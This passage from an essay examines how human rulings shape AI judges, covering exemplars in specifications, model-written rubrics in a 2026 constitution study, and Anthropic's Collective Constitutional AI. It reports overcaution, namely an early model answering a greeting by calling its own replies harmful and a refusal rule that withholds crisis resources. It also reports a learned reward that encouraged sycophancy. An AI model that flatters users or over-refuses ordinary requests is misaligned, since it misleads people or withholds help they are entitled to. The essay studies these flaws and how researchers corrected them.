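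A rule can also start as a judgment about a particular case. When annotators ranked replies to users who mentioned self-harm, some favoured those with the number of a US suicide hotline, which is useless to people elsewhere. Under the rules for soft refusals, the desired answer provides no resources or references at all. This prevents the problem the researchers had noticed, but it also counts against a reply with the right number for the user's country, which a person judging that case afresh might well allow.

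### Examples inside the specification

People who write rules tend to add examples to them. Mu and colleagues illustrate their proposition about judgmental language with "That request is reprehensible", and their content policy lists sample requests for its categories. They note that human annotators often need examples too. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, follows many of its rules with sample requests and pairs of better and worse answers.

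A judge prompt that includes such a document contains decided cases even if it has no separate exemplars. A prompt can therefore be "zero-shot" in its layout and still contain any number of human rulings.

An example's position does matter to the people who maintain the prompt. An example placed beneath a rule is tied to that rule, and anybody who edits the rule will see it. Bai and colleagues' verdicts were not tied to particular principles, since a random principle appeared above each one. Outsiders can also criticize an example in a public specification, whereas few readers look at the appendix of a technical paper.

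Examples can also move from the judge's prompt to the prompt that generates its grading criteria. Lambert describes a newer practice in which a model writes a separate list of criteria, called a rubric, for each training question, and a judge grades answers against it. One prompt he reprints asks for 7 to 20 criteria for a science question and includes samples from a physics problem. In the samples, stating that energy is conserved is essential, while failing to mention that friction is negligible is a pitfall with a penalty of one or two points. The prompt's writer decided how serious each omission was for that one problem, and the model has to make the same kind of decision for every other question, using the samples as a guide.

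### Exemplars written by a model

In the academic paper *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's 2026 constitution into 329 rubric items. Each item defines a behaviour, quotes the relevant passage and describes the levels of a scoring scale. The experiments used 89 of the items, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote worked examples of how to grade an answer for 86 of them.

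The graders were three smaller models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Gemma alone produced about 2.35 million grades. The researchers used exemplars to make grading more accurate and more stable across models. In a separate step, each model ranked whole answers without exemplars, given only the user's original prompt and the full constitution. This choice fits the pattern in the star ratings, because a numerical scale is a convention that a grader has to learn.

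The rankings made without exemplars had a flaw. The researchers fitted a reward that predicts these rankings as a weighted sum of the 89 rubric scores, and it contained an incentive for sycophancy (changing a judgment to please the user), even though the whole constitution was in the prompt. After they added a penalty for sycophancy, the models they trained on the corrected reward depended much less on users' stated opinions. A larger judge might have ranked the answers better, but the researchers could see the flaw because the reward was a sum of named parts that a person could inspect.

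People also had to correct the definition of sycophancy. A model wrote the first version, which relied on signs such as praise. Gaebler and colleagues objected that praise can be deserved. In the revised version, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, obtains a fresh answer and checks whether the assessment has changed. Better exemplars would not have solved this problem, because detecting sycophancy requires comparing two answers.

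Earlier human judgments also remained in the process. Models graded a fixed set of answers repeatedly to find inconsistent items, and other models rewrote those items. One check on each rewrite was whether the average score difference between answers people had preferred and answers they had rejected kept the same sign. These preferences came from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data, in which crowdworkers compared chatbot replies. The crowdworkers made their choices years before the constitution existed, but those choices now help determine which readings of it are acceptable.

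When a model drafts an exemplar, a person's remaining role is to select or approve it. How much judgment this adds depends on how often the reviewer objects. By the measure used earlier for verdicts, a reviewer who approves 90% of drafts supplies about 0.47 bits per draft on average, and one who approves everything supplies none. The second reviewer may still be conscientious. If every draft is good, the exemplars agree with human judgment without having come from it. However, the approval record would be the same if the reviewer had approved every draft without reading it.

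Model-written exemplars also spread one model's interpretation to others. In this project, Claude's reading of the constitution guided graders from Google, Alibaba and OpenAI. That should make the graders agree more, which is useful, but their agreement would then be weak evidence that they are right. Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI-generated data is less noisy than human preference data but more biased. Eighty-six sets of exemplars written by one model are likely to err in the same direction, and those errors do not average out in training.

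### When the public writes the principles

If exemplars are rulings, it matters who writes them when somebody else writes the constitution. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Researchers made many decisions between the votes and the finished principles. They removed duplicates from the 275 statements left after moderation, merged similar ideas and changed the wording to suit the training method. Three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination became one principle that begins "Choose the response that least encourages racism or sexism". Anthropic acknowledges that turning statements into principles was subjective. The four people who led the project did this work themselves, according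 to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024).

Anthropic then trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own constitution, following the procedures in Bai and colleagues' 2022 paper. The company's post says that any differences between the two models could come only from the constitutions, and it never mentions exemplars. If the team followed the procedures closely, both models learned from the same researcher-written exemplars, and nothing suggests that the public had any influence on them.

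This design is right for a controlled experiment but less satisfactory as a way of giving the public control. One of the public principles favours "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". People who voted for balance might not have approved the rebuke in Anthropic's welfare exemplar, which they had never seen. If that exemplar was still in the prompt, it showed the model how to treat a political complaint under the constitution they supported.

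Researchers also chose the cases to which they applied the principles. Both models used the same database of prompts, and Anthropic later thought this was probably a mistake, because some public principles had little bearing on those prompts. A principle about accessibility for people with disabilities has little effect if hardly any conversations raise the subject. The essay outline in the 2022 exemplars raised the same problem.

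Early versions of both models were annoying. When a user wrote "hey", one answered that its previous responses had been inappropriate and harmful. Anthropic traced this to too much harmlessness data in the preference model's training, and gave that data less weight based on human evaluations. The reply also sounds like the opening of a revision, so its wording may have come from the first stage of training. Either way, a person had to decide how much harmlessness was too much, which neither constitution specified.

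The finished models differed only modestly. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. Users found the two models equally helpful and harmless, and their political leanings were similar. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, which may be enough to explain the similarity. Shared exemplars could also have kept the models alike, but the experiment can't separate the two causes because it had no second set of exemplars for comparison.

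In pilot runs without examples, participants were often confused and proposed rules that were out of scope, so the organisers supplied 21 sample statements. Anthropic thinks these probably had little effect on the final constitution, since participants soon saw many statements from one another, but concedes that it could have chosen a different set. This is the format view applied to people, and it is open to the same objection.

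The public could also have voted on the six comparisons in the judge's prompt. Participants cast 34 votes each on average, so six more would have added little work. The voting platform had already sorted participants into two groups with different opinions, and the organisers kept only statements that both groups supported. The same test would have shown which of the researchers' verdicts both groups accepted.
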